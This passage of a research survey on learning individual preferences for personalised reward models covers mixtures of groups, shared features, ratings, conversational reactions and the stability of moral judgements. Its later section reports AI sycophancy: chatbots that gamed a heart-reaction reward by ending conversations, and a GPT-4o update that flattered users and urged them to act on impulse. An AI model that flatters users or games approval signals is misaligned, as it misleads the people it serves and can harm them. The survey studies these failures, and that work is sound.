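The groups' weights are unknown at the start, so the fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, then re-estimates each group's weights from its members' answers. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

Some mixtures of preferences can't be told apart, however many people answer. Suppose each person compares A with B once, and half of them choose A. This could mean that half the population always prefers A and the other half always prefers B, or that everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases, because everyone in a divided population would repeat their first answer, while about half of an indifferent population would switch. The data therefore need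 to include several answers from at least some people and record who gave each one.

Full rankings contain more information, but they still may not determine the mixture of groups that produced them. Three replies can be ranked in six orders, and the frequencies of those orders give five independent numbers. A mixture of three Plackett–Luce groups, each with its own strengths for the replies, has eight unknowns (two for each group's strengths and two for the group sizes). If each person ranks the replies only once, many different mixtures will predict the same frequencies. More replies per ranking or more rankings per person can remove the ambiguity, as can assuming that people's utilities depend on a few features.

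Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, grouped 388 train travellers in Switzerland by their choices. Each traveller made nine choices, each between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. A neural network learned to score how well each route served each value, and these scores were the same for everyone. Each group had its own weight for each value, and the three weights had to be positive and add up to 1.

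With a single group, the model matched 80.7 percent of the average traveller's choices. With three groups it matched 84.5 percent, or about one more correct choice for every three travellers. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the procedure puts each person in whichever group fits their choices best. The largest group, about 262 people, put nearly all its weight on comfort. A second group of about 88 put 70 percent on time, and the remaining 38 or so put 89 percent on cost.

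The model didn't use the travellers' reasons for their trips, but these differed between the groups in plausible ways. Business trips were more than twice as common in the time-saving group as in the sample overall, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost-saving group. This suggests that the groups are real. However, they may be groups of trips as much as of people, because someone who pays for speed on a business trip may prefer a cheap ticket at the weekend.

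The weights also depend on how the model defines "comfort". The researchers specified that a route with fewer changes and more frequent trains is more comfortable. In the 28 percent of cases where one route was better on only one of these, they didn't specify which was more comfortable. With a single group, the model put 99 percent of the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that, in the unspecified cases, the comfort score was fitted to predict the choices. If so, the 99 percent doesn't mean that Swiss travellers care almost only about comfort.

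The data didn't determine the number of groups either. Whenever the researchers allowed more groups, up to 12, the procedure used all of them. Two groups scored best on their measure of the trade-off between fit and distinctness, but they chose three because two barely improved the fit.

Later work extends the approach to sequences of decisions, but so far only with simulated data. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn a separate way of behaving for each group. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) aim to learn one agent's values from its behaviour.

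### Learning the features as well

All these methods need a list of features. Barreto and colleagues trained a neural network that finds the features itself, so only the weights must be estimated for each new person. They call this design a *reward-feature model*.

The method replaces a language model's final layer with several outputs, one for each feature. Each annotator has a weight for each output. Training adjusts the features and all the annotators' weights together so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts what each annotator chose. The features have to be useful for many annotators because everyone shares them.

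For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the user's weights are unknown. Ordinary logistic regression estimates them from the differences in features between the replies the user chose and the ones they rejected. This step is concave and therefore reliable, whereas training the features and weights together is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

The features have to be learned from data that identify the annotators. Barreto and colleagues also tried training an ordinary pooled reward model first, then fitting each new user's weights to its internal features. This predicted about 63 percent of the users' choices correctly, no better than the pooled model alone. Pooled training does not favour keeping information about tastes that cancel out across annotators, so a developer may not be able to personalise the model later just by adding weights.

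#### More answers or more annotators

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its true error on the whole population. For a fixed model, with m annotators who each give n answers, the gap is at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / (3m).

W is how much the error varies from answer to answer within one person, and B is how much the average error varies between people. g depends on the confidence required and is about 3.7 for 95 percent confidence.

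Only W is divided by n, so more answers from the same annotators reduce the part of the gap that comes from variation within each person, but not the part that comes from sampling too few people. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and W and B are both 0.05. With 20 annotators who give ten answers each, the bound is 0.217. Unlimited answers from the same 20 people would lower it only to 0.211. Collecting the original 200 answers from 200 people, one each, would lower it to 0.067.

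By this measure, having only 40 annotators seriously limits the Reddit dataset, even though each made thousands of comparisons. But to learn what individuals want, a model still needs some people to answer more than once. Otherwise it can't separate disagreement from noise, as the divided and indifferent populations show. The bound also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the eventual users, which paid annotators often aren't.

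#### Predicting new users' choices

To test the model, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of replies, such as length, the number of adverbs and the number of synonyms of words in the question. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each feature. Sixty of them served as annotators for training, and another 500 served as the new users. The model was not given the 13 features and had to learn its own.

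| Answers from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model, which needs no answers from the new user, was correct 62.6 percent of the time. The personalised model did worse than this with five answers and better with ten. For new users, it reuses the features learned from other people but not those people's typical weights. Pulling each new user's weights towards the average would probably help those who have given only a few answers.

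The simulated users were also easier to learn about than people, because they always chose the reply with the higher weighted sum and their tastes had exactly the form that the model assumes. The test shows that the method can recover such tastes when they exist, but not how many answers a real person would have to give or whether real people's tastes are a weighted sum of a few dozen features.

### Variations on shared features

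Several groups independently arrived at nearly the same design. One version is *LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modelling. "Low-rank" refers to a table of utilities with a row for each person and a column for each reply. If two features determine everyone's utilities, two well-chosen columns determine all the others, and the table has rank two. In the table for Ana, Ben and Chloe, for example, the utility of C is always 0.7 times the utility of A plus 0.7 times the utility of B. A low rank means that a few answers from a new person can predict many others, and *LoRe* reports better predictions for new users than the methods it was compared with.

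Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same structure, but after each answer from a new user, their system next asks about the pair of replies whose predicted utility gap is most uncertain. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

They also point out that the split into features and weights isn't unique. If we replace detail and warmth with two new features, detail plus warmth and detail minus warmth, Ana's weights change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and Chloe's change from (0, 6) to (3, −3), but every utility stays the same. Data about choices therefore can't show which pair of features is right. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which settles the overall size of the numbers but still allows many equivalent sets of features. A learned weight therefore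 can't be interpreted until someone works out what its feature measures.

The researchers tried to do this by showing GPT-4 the replies that scored highest and lowest on each feature and asking it for a label. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched traits they had given their simulated users. With real users, there would be no list of true traits to check the labels against.

A few answers also leave many sets of weights plausible. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) adapts the factorized model to represent this uncertainty instead of treating one estimate as exact.

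#### Ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents two models, one of which uses distance instead of a weighted sum. Each person has an *ideal point* in a space that the model learns, and the closer a reply is to that point, the more the person likes it. This model can represent someone who wants some detail but not too much, whereas a weighted sum would need a squared feature to do so.

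To save data, PAL describes each person as a blend of a few shared prototypes. A new user needs only one number per prototype, and these numbers can't be negative and must add up to 1. This borrows from other people more strictly than shrinkage does. A hierarchical model will give an unusual person unusual weights if they answer enough questions, but a blend can never go beyond its prototypes. If we blended weights in the same way, with Ana and Ben as the only prototypes, Chloe's weight on warmth could not exceed 0.3 however many questions she answered.

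On the Reddit summaries, PAL predicted about 92 percent of new users' choices after ten examples from each user. But the test replaced the annotators' own choices with a version of the data in which one group always prefers longer summaries and the other always prefers shorter ones, so the model only had to work out which of two rules a user followed. On people's real choices between AI-generated images, PAL was 2 percent more accurate than the previous best model trained on the same data.

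#### Features with names

The feature-aware model of Thonet and colleagues has no unlabelled features, because a language model names them before anyone answers a question. It fits each user's weights separately, so a user's answers can stay on their own device and an unusual user's weights aren't shifted towards the majority's. But each user has to give enough answers to estimate 20 weights from those answers alone.

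The features also don't depend on which annotators took part, but they do depend on what the language model listed. The test data can't show whether it missed anything important. A list of 20 features easily covers the three either-or traits in one of the two datasets, which had just eight simulated users, one for each combination of expert or child-friendly, detailed or concise, and friendly or impersonal.

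### Simulated users and human judges

Most evidence about personalised reward models comes from simulated users like these. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares such models on three common benchmarks, all with simulated users. In two, users care about different aspects of a reply's quality. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user is a different combination of existing reward models.

Shenfeld and colleagues can learn shared features reliably only if several people judge the same pairs of replies, and most public datasets don't have that overlap. PRISM's users each had their own conversations, so the researchers used language models to simulate about 50 judgements per prompt. Their results on PRISM therefore depend partly on simulated answers, even though the original data came from people.

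They also tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared two replies to each of 30 prompts. The system learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the last 15, one reply was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted reply 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent.

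This is encouraging, especially since the features came from simulated users and the weights came from only 15 answers, but the comparison doesn't show that the personal weights caused the improvement. If most volunteers simply preferred shorter replies than GPT-4o gives by default, making the same adjustment for everyone might have worked as well. Giving some volunteers replies adapted to someone else's weights would have tested this.

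Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a harder test from 2,830 real questions. For each question, a language model wrote one reply to meet the user's stated needs and one to ignore them, and human annotators checked the replies. The best reward model picked the right reply 75.9 percent of the time on its best topic. PAL scored between 49 and 51 percent, about the same as guessing.

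Those figures are weak evidence of how well weights can be learned from several answers, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt the personalised methods to fit. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had no information about the individual users. It may have done well partly because the replies that ignored the user's needs were also slightly worse in general. Annotators rated their helpfulness between 4.3 and 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.9 or higher for the others. Gemini 3 Flash had also generated both sets of replies.

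In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used language models to extract facts about users, such as their job or preferred style, from their real conversations. Human annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new prompt, and five language models then wrote replies with and without those facts. Three annotators compared the replies and, in 54.6 percent of cases, rated the personalised one no better than the generic one.

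The researchers also trained reward models to predict these ratings. The predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the annotators' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is much weaker than the results with simulated users, but it doesn't show that personal weights fail, because each reward model gave one prediction for all the annotators and couldn't allow for their different tastes. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another, so the models predicted the ratings about as well as one annotator's ratings predict another's. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, and the people whose conversations the study used never rated the replies.

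The study gives a strong reason to distrust language models as judges of personalisation. Every model Zhang and colleagues tested rated the personalised replies more highly than people did, and the best had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings. Some rated replies higher for merely mentioning a fact about the user, which made little difference to the human annotators. Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to judge their simulated tests, where adapted replies won 77 to 85 percent of comparisons after 5 to 20 answers. Those win rates may be inflated for the same reason, so the volunteers' 67 percent is a better guide to what real users would notice.

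## Praise, ratings and written comments as evidence of preference

Outside surveys and annotation jobs, people rarely compare alternatives side by side. Someone using an assistant usually sees one reply, and may praise it, complain about it, tap a thumbs-up or say nothing. These signals reflect how good one reply was rather than which of two was better, so the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't apply to them directly. An analyst can still use them as evidence about a person's weights, but needs a model of how someone with particular weights would rate or comment.

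### From comments to weights

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) developed a way to infer preference weights from written comments. In their game, a learner steers a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. After each round, a teacher who can see how many points each shape is worth sends the learner chat messages. The points act as the teacher's preference weights, and the learner has to work them out from the messages.

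The method splits each message into a *sentiment* score, which says how positive or negative the wording is, and the features that the message refers to. Those features depend on the kind of remark:

| Remark | Features it refers to |
|---|---|
| "Good job" | The shapes the robot has just collected |
| "You should have gone left" | The shapes on the left, which the robot didn't collect |
| "Pink circles are bad" | Pink circles, whatever the robot did |

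The method then models the sentiment as the average weight of those features plus random noise, and infers the weights by *Bayesian linear regression*. It starts with a normal distribution for each weight and updates it after every message. Sumers and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.5 and gave each weight a starting mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts most weights between −10 and 10.

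Suppose the teacher writes that light-blue squares are valuable, and the message has a sentiment of +13. The new estimate of the weight on light-blue squares is

13 × 25 / (25 + 0.5) = 12.7.

This is the shrinkage formula with a population mean of zero. The remark gets 98 percent of the influence, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 5 to 0.7, so a single remark almost determines the weight. If a second message about the same squares had a sentiment of −16, the estimate would drop to −1.5 and its standard deviation would fall to 0.5. The method would then assign high confidence to a value that neither remark supports. The researchers chose the noise variance by searching for a value that worked well in the game. A system that learns from months of casual remarks would probably need a much larger variance.

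General praise is less informative. Suppose the robot collects equal numbers of blue squares and yellow circles, and the teacher writes "good job", with a sentiment of +17. Both weights rise to 16.3, because the teacher didn't specify which shapes the praise was for. The standard deviation of each falls only to 3.6, and the analyst learns nothing about the difference between the two weights. Similarly, if Chloe praised reply C, which is as detailed as it is warm, the method would raise her weights on detail and warmth equally.

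To collect real messages, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play ten rounds each. Teachers tended to describe the shapes at first and switch to praise as the learners improved. The researchers then recruited another 148 people to teach one of three computer models. The "literal" model works as described above. The "pragmatic" model also assumes that a shape mentioned without any evaluation is good, and that shapes the teacher doesn't mention are not worth collecting. The third is a neural network trained on the human pairs' games to predict the weights directly.

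| Learner | Average score (% of the highest possible) |
|---|---|
| Literal model | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 |
| Human learners | 44.3 |

The human learners also saw their score after each round and the models did not, so the pragmatic model came close to human performance with less information. In a separate test on recorded messages, it scored 58.2 percent when it learned only from descriptions of features and 50.4 percent when it learned only from praise and criticism.

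The pragmatic model's assumptions suit a game in which only a few shapes matter at a time, but they could easily mislead an assistant. If Ana praised a reply for its detail, the model would lower its estimate of her weight on warmth, even though she hadn't mentioned warmth. The experimenters also gave the teachers their preferences by assigning points to shapes that are easy to name. The study therefore shows that people can communicate weights they already know, but not that their comments reveal tastes they have never put into words.

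### Ratings and personal thresholds

Sentiment scoring counts an enthusiastic person's "amazing" as stronger evidence than a reserved person's "fine", even if both people mean the same thing. Star ratings have the same problem, because some people give five stars to anything acceptable and others almost never do.

In the *ordered logit* model, a rating depends on how many thresholds a person's utility passes, after the addition of random noise:

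P(rating above s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility − threshold s)).

A five-star scale has four thresholds, and a choice between thumbs-up and thumbs-down has one. The standard model uses the same thresholds for everyone, but analysts can extend it by giving each person their own. Suppose Ben's utility for reply A is 0.9 and Ana's is 1, but Ben is generous, with a threshold of −2, and Ana is strict, with a threshold of 2. Ben will give the reply a thumbs-up 95 percent of the time, and Ana 27 percent of the time. An analyst who assumed that both had a threshold of 0 would estimate their utilities as 2.9 and −1.

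Personal thresholds correct this error, but analysts must also estimate them from each person's few answers. They can shrink the thresholds towards the population average, as they do with weights. The thresholds describe how each person uses the scale, but they don't establish that one person's five stars represent as much benefit as another's.

*Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) uses a similar model with normal noise, and shows that a rating is most informative when the utility is close to a threshold, because far from any threshold nearly everyone gives the same rating. If Chloe's threshold is 0, for example, she will give a thumbs-up to B 99.8 percent of the time and to C 98.5 percent of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take several hundred reactions to each reply. If she compared the two directly, she would choose B 86 percent of the time, so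 a few comparisons would be much more useful.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a method, R4, that avoids thresholds by using only the order of the ratings. R4 takes one recording of a robot's behaviour from each rating level and adjusts the reward model until its scores put the recordings in the same order. The researchers tested it with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The researchers trained separate reward models for each participant, so one person's use of the scale couldn't distort another's results.

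Robots trained with R4 learned faster than robots trained with an earlier rating-based method, and participants reported a low workload, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the human study didn't test methods that learn from comparisons. R4 matched or beat those methods in other tests, but a computer generated all the feedback in them. The computer's ratings were perfectly consistent, whereas the participants often gave different ratings to behaviour that the task's own scoring treated as similar.

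Annotators comparing two replies can also rate how much better one is, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes methods that add a margin to the Bradley–Terry model to reflect how strong the preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead learns thresholds on the difference in utility, and reports consistent improvements over treating every preference as equally strong. These ratings could help distinguish Ana from Ben, who both prefer A to C but by different amounts, as long as both mean the same thing by "slightly".

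### Reactions in real conversations

People also show what they think of a reply by what they write next. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on these reactions, using a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82 percent expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

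To get more positive examples, the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction, though a user might also ask one because the reply was unclear. They sorted the reactions into ordered levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded those that remained ambiguous, which left 186,000 examples. The reward model estimates the probability that a reaction will exceed each level, as in standard ordered logit. It treats all users alike, so it doesn't account for some being harder to please than others.

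The larger of the two resulting models chose the better reply 69.7 percent of the time on the hardest part of one benchmark, where the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8 percent. On another benchmark it scored 86 percent, while the best conventional model scored 95.1 percent. When Peng and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, they got better results by drawing it from ten times as many users. This fits Barreto and colleagues' finding that adding people helps more than adding answers from the same people.

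Some users complained angrily when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. The researchers corrected the labels in 572 such cases. Without those corrections, the smaller model's accuracy at recognising appropriate refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent, while its accuracy at preferring helpful replies when requests were harmless rose from 72 to 97 percent. The 572 labels therefore largely determined whether the model favoured refusing or complying, and the researchers had to decide which complaints should count.

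### Reasons attached to choices

Adding a reason to a comparison can resolve an ambiguity that more comparisons of the same kind can't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red in the training data, a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone, and will then score a small red box above a large blue one. The reason "because it is larger" identifies size as the feature that mattered.

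One method converts the reason for a choice into a direction in the model's internal representation. It then splits each option's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training pushes the part along that direction to account for the choice. A stricter version also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both options.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which they swapped the colours after training. In one task, a model trained without reasons on that task alone chose correctly 54 percent of the time after the swap. A model trained without reasons on two tasks reached 60 percent, and adding reasons raised this to 82 percent. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy was still 78 percent. However, the researchers generated all the choices and reasons automatically, so every reason was true. People may give a reason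 that sounds sensible but had little to do with their choice.

The reason someone gives for a choice can be true and still mislead about their preferences. Suppose Ana compares only A with B and says she chose A because it is more detailed. Someone with weights of (5, 4) would say the same, because A's only advantage over B is detail. The strict version of the method would tend to imply that neither person cares about warmth, which is true of Ana but not of the other person. Hwang and colleagues offer a looser version for cases where other features also matter, in which the stated reason only has to account for more of the difference than everything else does.

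Longer written critiques can also show whether a reward model predicts people's choices for the right reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two replies before choosing between them. A model can often guess correctly between two options, and they estimate that 20 to 30 percent of correct choices came with flawed critiques. In one of their examples, a model chooses the right answer to a history question but praises its structure and misses the factual errors in the other answer.

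The researchers therefore gave models an extra reward when their critique made the same main points as a human's, which improved the models' predictions. The estimate of how many critiques were flawed depends on a similar comparison with human critiques, so it may count a sound objection as flawed if the human annotator didn't raise it.

### Fitting rankings and ratings together

An analyst who has both rankings and ratings from the same person can fit one set of weights to all of them. The ranking has a probability under the Plackett–Luce model, and each rating has a probability under ordered logit. If the answers are independent once the weights are known, the log-likelihoods add up:

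total = log P(ranking, given weights) + sum of log P(each rating, given weights and thresholds).

The same weights determine the utilities in both parts, so each kind of answer helps to estimate them. The thresholds affect only the ratings.

Ana's ranking of A, C, B shows why this can help. Someone with weights of (−1, −3), who dislikes both detail and warmth, would give that ranking with probability 0.42, compared with 0.32 for Ana's actual weights of (1, 0). The ranking alone slightly favours the wrong weights. If Ana also gives A and C a thumbs-up, and the analyst knows her threshold is 0, the probability of those two ratings is 0.49 with her actual weights and 0.015 with the wrong ones. Her actual weights are then about 24 times as likely as the wrong ones to produce both the ranking and the ratings.

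This relies on knowing the threshold. A person with weights of (−1, −3) and a threshold of −4 would also usually give both replies a thumbs-up. The analyst can estimate the threshold from ratings of a wider range of replies, but only relative to the person's utilities. Ratings may also be noisier than rankings, in which case the model needs a separate scale for each. If Ana ranks and rates the replies in one sitting, a passing mood could affect both, and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

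*A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) presents a related model for panels of judges and applies it to reviews of grant proposals. The model assigns each proposal an underlying quality, which determines both the scores it tends to receive and its place in the panel's typical ranking. Another parameter measures how closely the judges' rankings agree. The model estimates the proposals' quality as the panel sees it, but does not estimate each judge's preference weights.

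*Modeling Preferences* (2023) points out that this model uses scores and rankings without converting one into the other, and doesn't require a judge's answers to be consistent. For example, a judge can score one proposal higher than another but rank it lower. Converting the scores into ranks would discard the size of the differences between them and leave ties wherever a judge gave two proposals the same score.

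### Rewarding what pleases

Ratings and reactions record whether a reply pleased someone at the time. A system trained to earn approval can therefore learn to please people in ways that don't help them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions. Users left a heart on about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, treating every reply without a heart as a negative example, whether the user was annoyed or just didn't react. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight this reward model had, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

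The heaviest weight increased hearts by 28 percent, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, but lowered the chatbot's helpfulness score by 16 percent. A lighter weight increased hearts by 9.7 percent and lowered helpfulness by 4 percent. Users often left hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the heaviest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Hearts therefore partly measured when in the conversation a message came, and a model fitted to them could count this effect of timing as a preference.

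#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

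The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that optimising for reactions can cause harm, because their chatbots differed only in the weight given to hearts.

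OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar signals. The company tried the update on a small group of users, and measures such as thumbs-up reactions suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

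#### Why people reward agreement

People can prefer a sycophantic assistant even after trying alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6 percent of the time. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choices are therefore poor evidence about which advice is best, although they are good evidence that people like feeling understood.

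*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users can also approve of replies that may harm their relationships. Participants rated sycophantic replies about personal conflicts higher for quality and trust, and said they were more likely to return. But they were less willing to repair the conflict, by 28 percent in a study with hypothetical chats and 10 percent in one with live chats.

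Satisfying even a sincere preference for warmth can make an assistant less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. An assistant that gave Chloe more warmth might also give her more wrong answers, and her two weights don't measure how much she minds errors.

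*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can magnify a small bias in people's judgements. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 percent of its replies, and annotators prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 62 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then earns an extra reward of 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5β), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Agreement rises to 40 percent if β is 2 and to 65 percent if β is 4.

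They then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30 to 40 percent of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

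Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They don't test this, but if they are right, the bias would be a particular problem for thumbs-up data, which comes from users.

#### How much of the problem comes from preference data

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often people favoured agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right.

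The bias was larger when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts. The margin in favour of agreement there was 23.4 points. For the same kinds of claims, it was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. This difference fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions.

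Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three measures. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The models were small, and the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from a reward based on users' reactions, like the one OpenAI added. But it does mean removing biased comparisons would not be enough to prevent sycophancy, because much of it comes from earlier training.

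Personal information can make an assistant more sycophantic even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Conversations containing personal details also increased it, even when they came from a different simulated user.

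## Whether fitted weights capture what a person values

Flattery distorts the ratings people give while enjoying a conversation. Careful answers to serious questions should be better evidence of what someone values. Several researchers have tested this by asking people who should receive a donated kidney.

### The same question on another day

A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient through a kidney exchange. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney, and several sets can tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's moral judgements to break those ties. They asked 100 people which characteristics should count, then had 289 others compare eight fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily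 before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers assigned a strength of 1 to the young, healthy patient who rarely drank and 0.003 to the patient at the opposite extreme. When simulations used these strengths to break ties, the exchange matched the first kind of patient nearly twice as often as the second.

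The second-highest strength was 0.24, about a quarter of the highest. Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make saving the top-ranked patient four times as important, because the strengths only reflect how reliably people chose one patient over another. When they replaced the strengths with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the simulated matches hardly changed, so the order was enough for breaking ties. Each participant judged each pair only once, so the survey couldn't measure how settled their views were.

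In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs appeared in every session, with changes only to the order in which the patients and their characteristics were listed. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On the other three, where participants disagreed with each other, they gave it 86 to 88 percent of the time. If someone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, their answers in two randomly chosen sessions will differ about 24 percent of the time.

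A random utility model predicts some of this inconsistency, because people should waver when two options are nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and found that participants answered the divisive pairs more consistently when the fitted gap between the patients was larger (correlation 0.43). Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because on one pair participants took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds).

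A change in the weights themselves would be more worrying, so the researchers checked for one by training a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. This small gap understates how distinctive people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy. Even for a simulated person who followed fixed rules without any noise, the session models agreed on only 89 percent. The drop from 89 to 80 could come from changing weights, but ordinary noise in people's answers would also produce it.

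A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence of change. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to sessions further apart in time also agreed less. The correlation was only −0.12, but a constant amount of noise wouldn't produce a trend.

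Participants varied widely around the average. For 147 of them, both the repeated answers and the fitted models were relatively stable, and these people tended to rely more on their most important features as the sessions went on. Another 153 were relatively unstable on both measures. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, and in three of four tests their errors increased as the training data aged.

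When someone's weights change, an assistant has to follow the old ones, the new ones or some mixture. Suppose a participant gradually stops considering how long each patient has waited. The earlier answers are the better guide if the participant is tired, but the later ones are better if they have decided on reflection that waiting time doesn't matter. Keswani and colleagues point out that both explanations can fit the same choices, so researchers would have to ask people for their reasons.

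### Attention and risk

Even a stable pattern of answers can give the wrong weights if people notice some differences more easily than others. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as

log-odds = default tendency + attention × difference in value.

An even split in people's choices between two options can mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. For example, a reply with a subtle factual error might be chosen as often as a correct one because checking it takes too much effort.

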